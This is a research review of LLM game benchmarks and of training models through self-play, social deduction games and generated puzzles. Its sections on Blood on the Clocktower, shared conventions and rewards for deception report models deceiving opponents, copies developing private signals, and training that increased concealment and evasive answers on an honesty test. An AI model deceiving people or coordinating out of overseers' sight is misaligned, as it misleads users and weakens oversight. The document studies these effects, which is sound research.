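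The overall rating weights each game equally and can hide large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall but came last at Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. It wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, over twice as many as any other model, so some of its losses may have a technical cause. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings when the pool was smaller. Head to head, Opus won 54 games, drew 1 and lost 13 across four board games, but it lost all eight of their chess games and lost at poker by 118 matches to 82. Opus bet or raised in 49.6% of its poker actions, compared with 29.4% for Sol.

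The researchers tried to make the matches fair. In Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, so each pair of models plays again with the seats swapped. A poker match lasts 100 hands, and the models play duplicated hands, which reduces the effect of luck. The matches cost about $1.4 million at list prices, nearly three-quarters of it for poker, even though a scheduling program cut 62% of the planned matches by stopping early when one model was clearly better.

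### Against people and specialised programs

These ratings come from a pool that contains only language models, so Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,648 in Game Arena doesn't mean that it plays like a person rated 1,648 at a chess club. To make that comparison, the organisers would have to add rated people, or programs of known strength, to the pool.

*ChessArena* included such a program, Maia-1100, which imitates human amateurs rated about 1,100. It finished above every language model in 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so that result doesn't show how they would compare now. Kelly contrasts language models with Stockfish, a chess program that evaluates millions of positions per second. Plomecka and colleagues note that specialised programs already play two-player no-limit poker, the version in Game Arena, at a superhuman level.

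Four in a Row allows a stricter comparison because researchers have solved it. The first player can force a win on the standard board, so a model that moves first and loses must have made a mistake. A program that plays perfectly could identify the mistaken move, and could also catch errors that a weak opponent failed to exploit. A designer could therefore score every move in a solved game, as well as the result.

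### Plotting as a team

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, which resembles Werewolf but has more special roles. Good players try to execute a hidden Demon, who kills one of them each night. Copies of one model played as the good team against copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored about 430 Elo points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which implies it would win about 92% of their games. The sample is small for ranking many models, so the exact gap is uncertain.

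The transcripts are more informative than the ranking. In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that he had been evil, which made the Demon's story look true. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won. The plan depended on predicting what the good players would discover and what they would conclude from it, which no puzzle with a fixed answer requires.

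### Training by self-play

In self-play, one model supplies both players, so training needs no opponent from outside. The usual procedure for a two-player game is:

1. The game program sends the first player's view of the position to the model, which reasons and chooses a move.
2. The program carries out the move and sends the second player's view to the same model in a separate prompt, without the first player's hidden cards or reasoning.
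3. The turns alternate until the game ends. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The trainer subtracts a baseline, which is the result it would expect for that game and seat.
5. It updates the weights as in other RLVR, with the remainder as the advantage. The altered model then plays new games, so the opponent improves too.

Each seat needs its own baseline because the two rewards always add up to zero. Suppose the first player wins three-quarters of the games and none are drawn. The first player's average reward is then 0.5, and the second player's is −0.5. Subtracting these averages makes a win count 0.5 and a loss −1.5 in the first seat, while an unexpected win in the second seat counts 1.5.

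SPIRAL, a 2025 method, was an early test of whether such training improves reasoning outside the games. It used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game from TextArena, a library of text games. Its baseline was a running average of past results for each game and player position. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPIRAL showed gains in mathematical and general reasoning, and that its developers named the supply of new games as the main limit.

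Li and colleagues had language models invent more games, as other groups had done for puzzles. Fixed code handles the rewards and controls what each player can see, and one language model works from a description of each game to write only the rules specific to it. A model from a different family then implements the same description without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever produce different outcomes, the researchers discard the game. This produced 26 new games, which with SPIRAL's three came to 336 variants.

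With so many variants, each one comes up only rarely, so a running average for each soon goes out of date. The researchers' replacement blends the average of the latest plays of the same game with a prediction based on similar games. It also takes account of the position at each move:

$$A_k = R - b - \lambda V(s_k)$$

Here $R$ is the final result, $b$ is the blended baseline, $V(s_k)$ estimates how good position $s_k$ was before the move, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that estimate. In a game the player wins, a move from a poor position gets more credit than one from a winning position. But the formula doesn't measure the quality of the move itself, so a blunder can still get credit if the opponent overlooks it.

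Training had two stages. First, a small model learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself. Then the small model trained through its own self-play. The researchers compared the first stage with the same amount of imitation on the three SPIRAL games, and on ordinary problems in logic, tracking and mathematics. These are average scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and tracking:

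| Model | Before | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: SPIRAL games | Imitation: GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

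For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 17.0 points of the gain and self-play for 2.4. Most of the 17 points can't be due to the games, because imitating the same teacher on ordinary problems worked almost as well. The base model may have learned mainly to reason at length and finish its answers. For Mistral, ordinary problems worked better than any of the games. The extra games did help, since training on them worked better than training on SPIRAL's three for all four models. With the amount of data fixed, the Qwen model's average also rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23.

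The choice of baseline also mattered. With SPIRAL's running averages as the baseline, self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5% to 62.7%, and scores later fell well below the starting point.

### New games and new opponents

A model that wins more often after training may have learned to play well in general, or only to beat the opponent it trained against. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing both the game and the opponent.

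The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, three games in which a majority tries to expose a hidden team. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning as a single player, with frozen earlier copies of itself as teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B playing the opposing team. The reward depended on whether it won or lost, with a penalty for unreadable actions. The researchers tested the model on these games and on three new ones, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, with 360 matches for each set. As a further baseline, they gave the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5.

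| Qwen3-4B against Gemma-3-27B | Wins, training games | Wins, new games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy guide, no training | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation helped only on the games it covered, while reinforcement learning also helped on new ones. The 54.4% win rate on the new games is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the version of the model that did best on those games. In a second run, the model won 38.1% of them at the same point in training. Ten runs with a lighter training recipe averaged 45.8%, and all ended above the imitation score. After another 60 steps of the main run, the win rate rose to 85.6% on the training games but fell to 44.7% on the new ones.

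He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. Its win rate against Gemma on the training games rose to 68.6% within 40 steps, although it had never played Gemma in training. But training broke down near step 90, when the model began writing until it reached its length limit. Self-play needs no other model, but it is not always the best way to use a game.

### One opponent's habits

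The test against an unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, gave very different results for the two sides. The table combines all six games.

| Side | Opponent | Wins after imitation | Wins after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden team | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden team | Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

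The majority side improved by the same amount against both opponents. It had learned to agree on a suspect and vote together, which works against many kinds of player. In Werewolves, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37. The hidden team gained 22.5 points against Gemma but none against the new opponent, so it had apparently learned what Gemma would believe rather than how to deceive other players. Testing only against the training opponent would have missed this difference between the two sides.

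### Conventions shared by copies

Teammates can also come to rely on signals that outsiders wouldn't understand. In Game Arena's Coin Game, two copies of a model collect coloured coins for the same team and can't talk. One copy might learn that a step to the left means "I want the red coins". The signal works because the other copy learned the same habit, but a person or a different model wouldn't know what the step meant.

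He and colleagues found some behaviour of this kind. Majority players increasingly repeated their teammates' speeches almost word for word, which helped them vote together. The share of these repeated speeches rose from 19% to 39% after 120 steps. Some players repeated statements that contained their own names. A team of copies trained together won as often on the training games as a model trained in one seat, but won only about 47% of the new games.

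That gap is consistent with private conventions but doesn't prove they exist. In the main tests, every player on the trained model's team was a copy of it, so the results don't show how well it works with unfamiliar teammates. Patel's games and Game Arena's team games also use teams of identical models. A good score in any of these tests is weak evidence that a model would cooperate well with people or with another company's model. Teams that include them would test this directly.

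### Rewards for deception

In Werewolf, a player on the hidden team who tells the truth usually loses, so rewarding wins also rewards effective deception. He et al. used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label the speeches, and kept a label only if the quotation supporting it appeared in the speech. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22% of speeches after imitation, 34% in the main version and 40% after further training. The game's record couldn't expose these accusations, but it could expose statements the players knew to be false, which fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%.

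The same shift appeared outside the games in AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after the longest training, but answers that concealed or dodged the truth rose from 27% to 45%. There was no clear change in how often the model was truthful, so counting only false statements would have made it look more honest.

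Kelly argues that Werewolf lets researchers safely study whether models can manipulate others and detect manipulation. That is a good reason to use the game as a test, but training on its results can strengthen the manipulation that the test is meant to reveal. One option would be to train models only on the majority side, whose skills carried over to the new opponent. Kelly and colleagues trained both sides, so their results can't show whether the majority's skills would develop as well without practice at deceiving.

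## Does training on puzzles improve other reasoning?

Models trained on puzzles usually do better on other tests too, often by a lot on other logic problems and by less in mathematics. As with the gains from self-play on games, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the puzzles themselves, because some models have improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

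### Training on logic puzzles alone

Liu and colleagues trained the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models only on SynLogic puzzles. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it gave the correct answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the table includes Qwen's own instruct models and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. KOR-Bench and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) test logic and general reasoning, and the other three tests cover mathematics.

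| Model | KOR-Bench | BBEH | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 64.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 38.6% | 12.4% | 6.3% | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| SynLogic-7B | 48.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 71.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 10.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 68.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B instruct | 54.7% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 82.2% | 57.5% |
| SynLogic-32B | 62.2% | 25.5% | 19.6% | 82.0% | 57.5% |
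| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.6% | 19.2% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 85.0% |

SynLogic-32B's AIME score rose from 4.5% to 19.6% with no competition problems in its training, though a few of the puzzles involve arithmetic. Most of the gain in mathematics disappears when the comparison is with instruct models, which are a fairer baseline because base models often lose marks through poor formatting. SynLogic-32B is 9.6 points ahead of the 32B instruct model on AIME, or about three of the 30 problems, level with it on AMC 2023, and 0.2 points behind on MATH500. The distilled model solved about 22 AIME problems on average and SynLogic-32B about six, so training on puzzles does not replace training on good examples of mathematics.

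On BBEH, SynLogic-32B beat the distilled model by 6.3 points. However, SynLogic and BBEH both include Boolean expressions, word sorting, zebra puzzles and a truth-teller task called Web of Lies. Liu and colleagues confirmed that no problem was identical, but practice on the same kinds of problem would still help. SynLogic-7B scored 8.0% and the instruct model scored 12.4%. Always giving the most common answer would score 13.1%, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model reasons better.

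Both models' responses also grew longer, to an average of about 2,500 tokens at 7B and 4,000 at 32B, and more of them contained phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Working at greater length and checking the work could help a model in mathematics even if it learned no logic that mathematics needs.

### Adding puzzles to mathematics and code

A developer would probably add puzzles to other training data rather than use them alone. Liu and colleagues tried this first with the 7B base model, training one copy on 17,000 mathematics problems and another on those problems plus about 17,000 puzzles. After the same number of steps, the two copies did about equally well in mathematics, but the one trained with puzzles scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench. A pair of runs with 9,000 programming problems gave a similar result.

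Liu and colleagues call the mixed training more efficient because the mixed model did better after practising the same number of mathematics problems. But it had also practised about as many puzzles by then, so it had done about twice as much training. The comparison at equal training steps is more informative, and suggests that, for this model, puzzles could replace half of the mathematics practice without making its mathematics worse.

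At 32B, they trained on 35,000 mathematics and 9,000 programming problems, with and without 17,000 puzzles. Both runs had the same number of steps.

| Test | Mathematics and code | With puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |

The large gains are on the two tests that most resemble the puzzles. The 1.3-point gain on AIME is about three more correct answers in 240 attempts, which could easily be chance. Still, no score fell, even though the puzzles took up part of a fixed amount of training.

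*Enigmata* trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in two stages. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, half to puzzles and half to mathematics problems, and then went through reinforcement learning on a similar mixture. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.6% to 62.0% after imitation and fell slightly to 60.6% after reinforcement learning. So the gain in mathematics came from imitating a much stronger model's solutions, including its solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score on Enigmata's own test from 46.6% to 62.6%, and on KOR-Bench, which wasn't in the training data, from 61.0% to 65.0%. *Enigmata* reports no benefit to general reasoning from puzzles for a model of this size.

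They did see a gain in the much larger Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. They repeated its reinforcement learning for about the same number of steps, with 20,000 puzzles added to the original data. Its scores rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on AIME 2024, from 74.0% to 75.9% on AIME 2025, from 48.0% to 48.4% on a harder mathematics set called BeyondAIME, and from 77.3% to 78.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

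*Enigmata* calls this almost a "free lunch" because a program can generate most of the puzzles. But the largest gain, on AIME 2025, is little more than half of one problem out of 30. All four scores went up, which is mildly encouraging, but they come from a single pair of models, so one lucky training run could have raised them all. The puzzles also had the faults that *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* later corrected, and a set without those faults might produce larger gains.

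This appears to be the largest published experiment that isolates the effect of puzzles, but much stronger models have since replaced Seed1.5-Thinking. Whether puzzles help the frontier models of late 2026 is therefore an open question, at least outside the companies that train those models.

### From one category to another

Stojanovski and colleagues looked for transfer within Reasoning Gym by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on one category of tasks at a time and testing it on others. The table gives the starting scores and the changes in percentage points. A dash marks a combination they didn't report.

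| Tested on | Start | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
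| ARC pattern puzzles | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill in constraint satisfaction carried over. But when they trained the model on several games and tested it on one they had held back, its score rose only from 0% to 3.3%, or about five correct answers across three runs of 50 problems. That is too few to support their view that the model gained an entirely new ability. If the model learned so little that was useful in another game, better game-playing probably doesn't explain the gain in algebra.

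In the table, training on logic and training on games raised the cognition score by almost the same amount, and training on algebra and training on algorithms raised the arithmetic score by similar amounts. This would be a coincidence if each category taught a distinct skill, so they may all have taught the model something more basic, such as how to set out an answer that the verifier can extract. The reward included 0.2 for correct formatting, on top of 1.0 for a correct answer, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the quick early improvement to formatting. The scores in the table count only correct answers, but better formatting could still raise them because the verifier has to extract an answer before it can mark it correct.

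Formatting can't easily explain all of the gains, because the choice of training category sometimes mattered a good deal. Training on algorithms raised the geometry score by 22.3 points, compared with 6.0 for training on games.

They also trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on outside benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had more training steps, rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, a change small enough to be chance. On GSM8K, both gained half a point. Qwen may have gained more on MATH because the prompts had no worked examples to show it how to answer, while the GSM8K prompts had eight, or because GSM8K is easier.

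### Why random rewards sometimes work

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect on MATH500, even when training rewarded wrong answers. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained very little, as expected if the training mainly drew out abilities that ordinary instruction training had already drawn out. Using the official chat format also sharply lowered the base models' scores, so part of their apparent mathematical ability depends on the prompt.

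It is strange that random rewards have any effect, because they should push good and bad attempts up and down equally often. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. One is based on the limit on how far a single training step can change a token's probability. Suppose a step can multiply the probability by no less than 0.8 and no more than 1.2. A token at 2% can't rise above 2.4%. A token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so the limit doesn't stop it from rising but still stops it from falling below 72%. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already does most often, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that this kind of training mainly makes the model more confident in its usual choices.

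Another explanation is that some models had already memorised test problems and their answers, and almost any training might make them better at recalling those answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved across six benchmarks when the rewards were wrong, while Llama and OLMo 2 did not. But Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of recalling memorised answers than the older Qwen model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised those problems, but it could still have memorised the test problems.

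The remaining explanation is that stronger models benefit because more of their randomly rewarded attempts are good, and that the effect of the probability limit is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested whether the quality of the attempts is enough to explain the outcome. Two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different stages of pretraining, learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so something about the model itself must matter too.

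Researchers haven't settled which of the three explanations is right, and more than one may be. Under any of them, a Qwen model that does better on an old mathematics test after practising puzzles may have learned no mathematics from the puzzles. MATH500 and AIME 2024 both predate Qwen2.5, which Liu and colleagues used. The random-reward results mostly concern Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, so the effect on the general-purpose models could be smaller.

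### Which controls would settle it

The 2025 experiments compared puzzle training with no training, or with a mixture that left the puzzles out. Neither comparison separates new reasoning skill from better formatting or from abilities that the model already had. Three more runs from the same starting model, with the same number of steps and the same length limit, would help:

- a run that rewards any readable answer, right or wrong, to measure the effect of formatting and of finishing in time
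- a run with random rewards, to measure how much the model improves without learning from the puzzles
- a run on an equally large and varied supply of problems from another subject, to measure the effect of practice in general

If puzzle training beat all three, the improvement would be due to the puzzles themselves. The test problems should be newer than the model, to rule out memorized answers. The researchers should also test more than one model family and repeat each run, since two runs with identical settings can produce different results. Ning and colleagues did not make these comparisons either when they trained on hidden-rule games.

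### Text games against mathematics and code

To compare subjects, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B by the same method, one on 100 of GlyphBench's text games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three, and the original model, on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems, allowing three attempts at each and responses of up to about 32,000 tokens.

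| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Games | 63.5% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Code | 59.0% |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that practice on games can transfer better than practice on mathematics or code. The copy trained on games beat the copy trained on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, because they trained each copy only once. With limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, however, the mathematics copy did better than the games copy. It was also slightly ahead in the share of problems solved at least once in three attempts.

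The games provided more varied training because each could start from a new position every time, while the mathematics copy trained on the same 100 problems. If it also trained for 100 steps, it went through each problem about 32 times. It still scored within 1.2 points of the games copy, so a larger set of mathematics problems might have closed the gap.

Much of the improvement may come from finishing more responses within the length limit. Training on games cut the share of responses that hit the limit from 22.6% to 6.5%. If every unfinished response was wrong, accuracy on finished responses fell from about 72% to about 68%. A fall isn't surprising, because the trained model was finishing harder problems on which it had previously run out of space. But the figures provide no evidence that it reasoned more accurately on the problems it could already finish. Training on mathematics and code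 also reduced the number of unfinished responses.

Outside Reasoning Gym, the games made no clear difference. On seven sets of recent competition mathematics, the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two sets of software repairs, the scores went from 9.6% to 7.2% and from 8.0% to 8.9%, and neither change was statistically significant. The mathematics result is useful because the model already wrote good answers to such problems, so better formatting could add little to the score.

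### Puzzles as worked examples

Generated puzzles can serve as worked examples rather than as a source of rewards. In *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), the model learns to predict the stored answer to each problem. Because the model doesn't have to generate attempts, it can see many more problems with the same amount of computing. The paper's collection has 50 generators, for tasks that include planning, formal proofs, tables and small programs.

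They converted Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and a set of abstract symbol tasks called Procedural Warmup to the same form. Then they continued training several small base models on ordinary web text and instructions, with one of the four collections making up a fifth of the data. A control run had the same number of updates but no puzzles. The table shows the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

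| Added data | DROP (questions about a passage) | LogiQA (logic exam) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | BIG-Bench Hard (held-out part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

This comparison is stricter than most because it tests the puzzles against the text they replaced, over repeated runs, in a model outside the Qwen family. Reasoning Core improved scores on all four tests, but only the gain on DROP is large. The other gains are between 0.6 and 1.7 points, not much more than the variation between runs. DROP and Reasoning Core both require short answers, so part of the DROP gain may come from the model learning to be brief. The other three collections lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard,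 though two of them were designed for reinforcement learning, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Sileo and colleagues tried adding full solutions to the training data for some tasks, such as every step that a standard algorithm takes to find the shortest path through a graph. The steps were correct, but training on them consistently gave worse results than training on the answer alone, even when the researchers shortened the steps.

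They also audited the older collections and confirmed serious defects in nine SynLogic generators and 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks. One Reasoning Gym verifier gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank, and one SynLogic generator could produce puzzles whose clues contradicted the stored solution. The published results for both suites may therefore understate the benefit of training on well-made puzzles.

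### General reasoning without puzzles

Existing language tasks are an alternative to puzzles for broadening a model's reasoning. In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) used SuperNI, a collection of about 1,600 language tasks, such as identifying the order or cause of events, with answers written by experts. They rewrote tasks so that a program could check the answers, and removed questions that a small model always or never got right. To choose among 83 candidate tasks, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on each one separately and measured its performance on a small part of BBEH.

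The final set has 25,000 problems from 31 tasks. The researchers trained the same small model on it, and on two other broad collections for the same amount of computing. These are the shares of problems that each version solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Training data | BIG-Bench Hard | ZebraLogic | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 34.4% | 55.3% | 71.9% |
| General-Reasoner | 64.3% | 45.4% | 54.4% | 66.3% |
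| Nemotron-CrossThink | 69.9% | 49.1% | 55.7% | 70.0% |
| SUPERNOVA | 81.5% | 49.4% | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Training on SUPERNOVA raised the model's score on zebra puzzles by 15 points, and Nemotron-CrossThink, a broad set of questions and answers, raised it almost as much, though neither dataset was built around logic puzzles. A set of competition mathematics problems did little for the model's score on the rest of BBEH. Practice on varied language tasks can evidently improve puzzle-solving too, so developers who want broader reasoning can choose between such tasks and puzzles. Suvarna and colleagues didn't compare their data with SynLogic, Enigmata or Reasoning Gym, so it isn't known which works better.

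Formatting may again explain part of the gains. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on several kinds of BBEH problem from almost nothing to a respectable level, for example from 0% to 54.4% on geometric shapes and from 5.4% to 56.8% on Boolean expressions. The model could already reason well elsewhere, so it may have been failing these problems for a simple reason such as formatting.

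### What decides whether the training transfers

The strongest evidence is that transfer depends on the base model. Training on the same Reasoning Gym problems raised one model's MATH score by 9.7 points and another's by 1.1, and two versions of OLMo 2 responded differently to identical training data. In a broader test, Sileo and colleagues trained small models on one task at a time and ranked the tasks by how much they helped on outside problems. The rankings for two sizes of the same model agreed on 84% to 94% of task pairs. Rankings for different model families agreed on about 70% of pairs in Reasoning Core and Reasoning Gym, but on only about 35% in SynLogic, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A Llama model also improved with SUPERNOVA, so transfer isn't confined to Qwen, but a puzzle that helps one model family may not help another.

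There is moderate evidence that training on a wider variety of tasks helps. Zeng and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar environments improved as they added more training environments. When Sileo and colleagues cut Reasoning Gym down to the 50 tasks that looked most useful, most scores on outside tests fell. But Suvarna and colleagues got slightly worse results with the best 4, 8 or 16 tasks than with the best two. Their training was short and fixed in length, so each extra task left less time for better ones. The choice of task also mattered a lot. After training on a single task, the model scored between 13.9% and 21.5% depending on the task, and some tasks made it worse. Neither a task's difficulty nor its similarity to the test was a good predictor of how much it would help.

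Moderately hard puzzles are the easiest to learn from, but the evidence that they also transfer better is weaker. Sileo and colleagues found that the most useful tasks were those the model had partly learned by the end of training, while tasks it had mastered gave no extra benefit, but this is only a correlation. In *Enigmata*, training on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard puzzles led to 56.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for a mostly medium mixture, although the two led to about equal scores on the puzzles themselves. Each figure seems to come from one run.

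Mixing puzzles with other subjects is the safest choice, but the evidence mostly shows that it does no harm. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on a mixture, it improved in logic and kept its scores in mathematics and code. In the Enigmata experiments, training on everything together gave a higher AIME score than training in stages (58.8% against 55.6%), and too many puzzles in the second stage made the model forget earlier skills. There is little evidence that puzzles are an especially good way to improve performance in mathematics. When Yang, Wang and colleagues compared four sources of training data, Enigmata's puzzles improved it the least.
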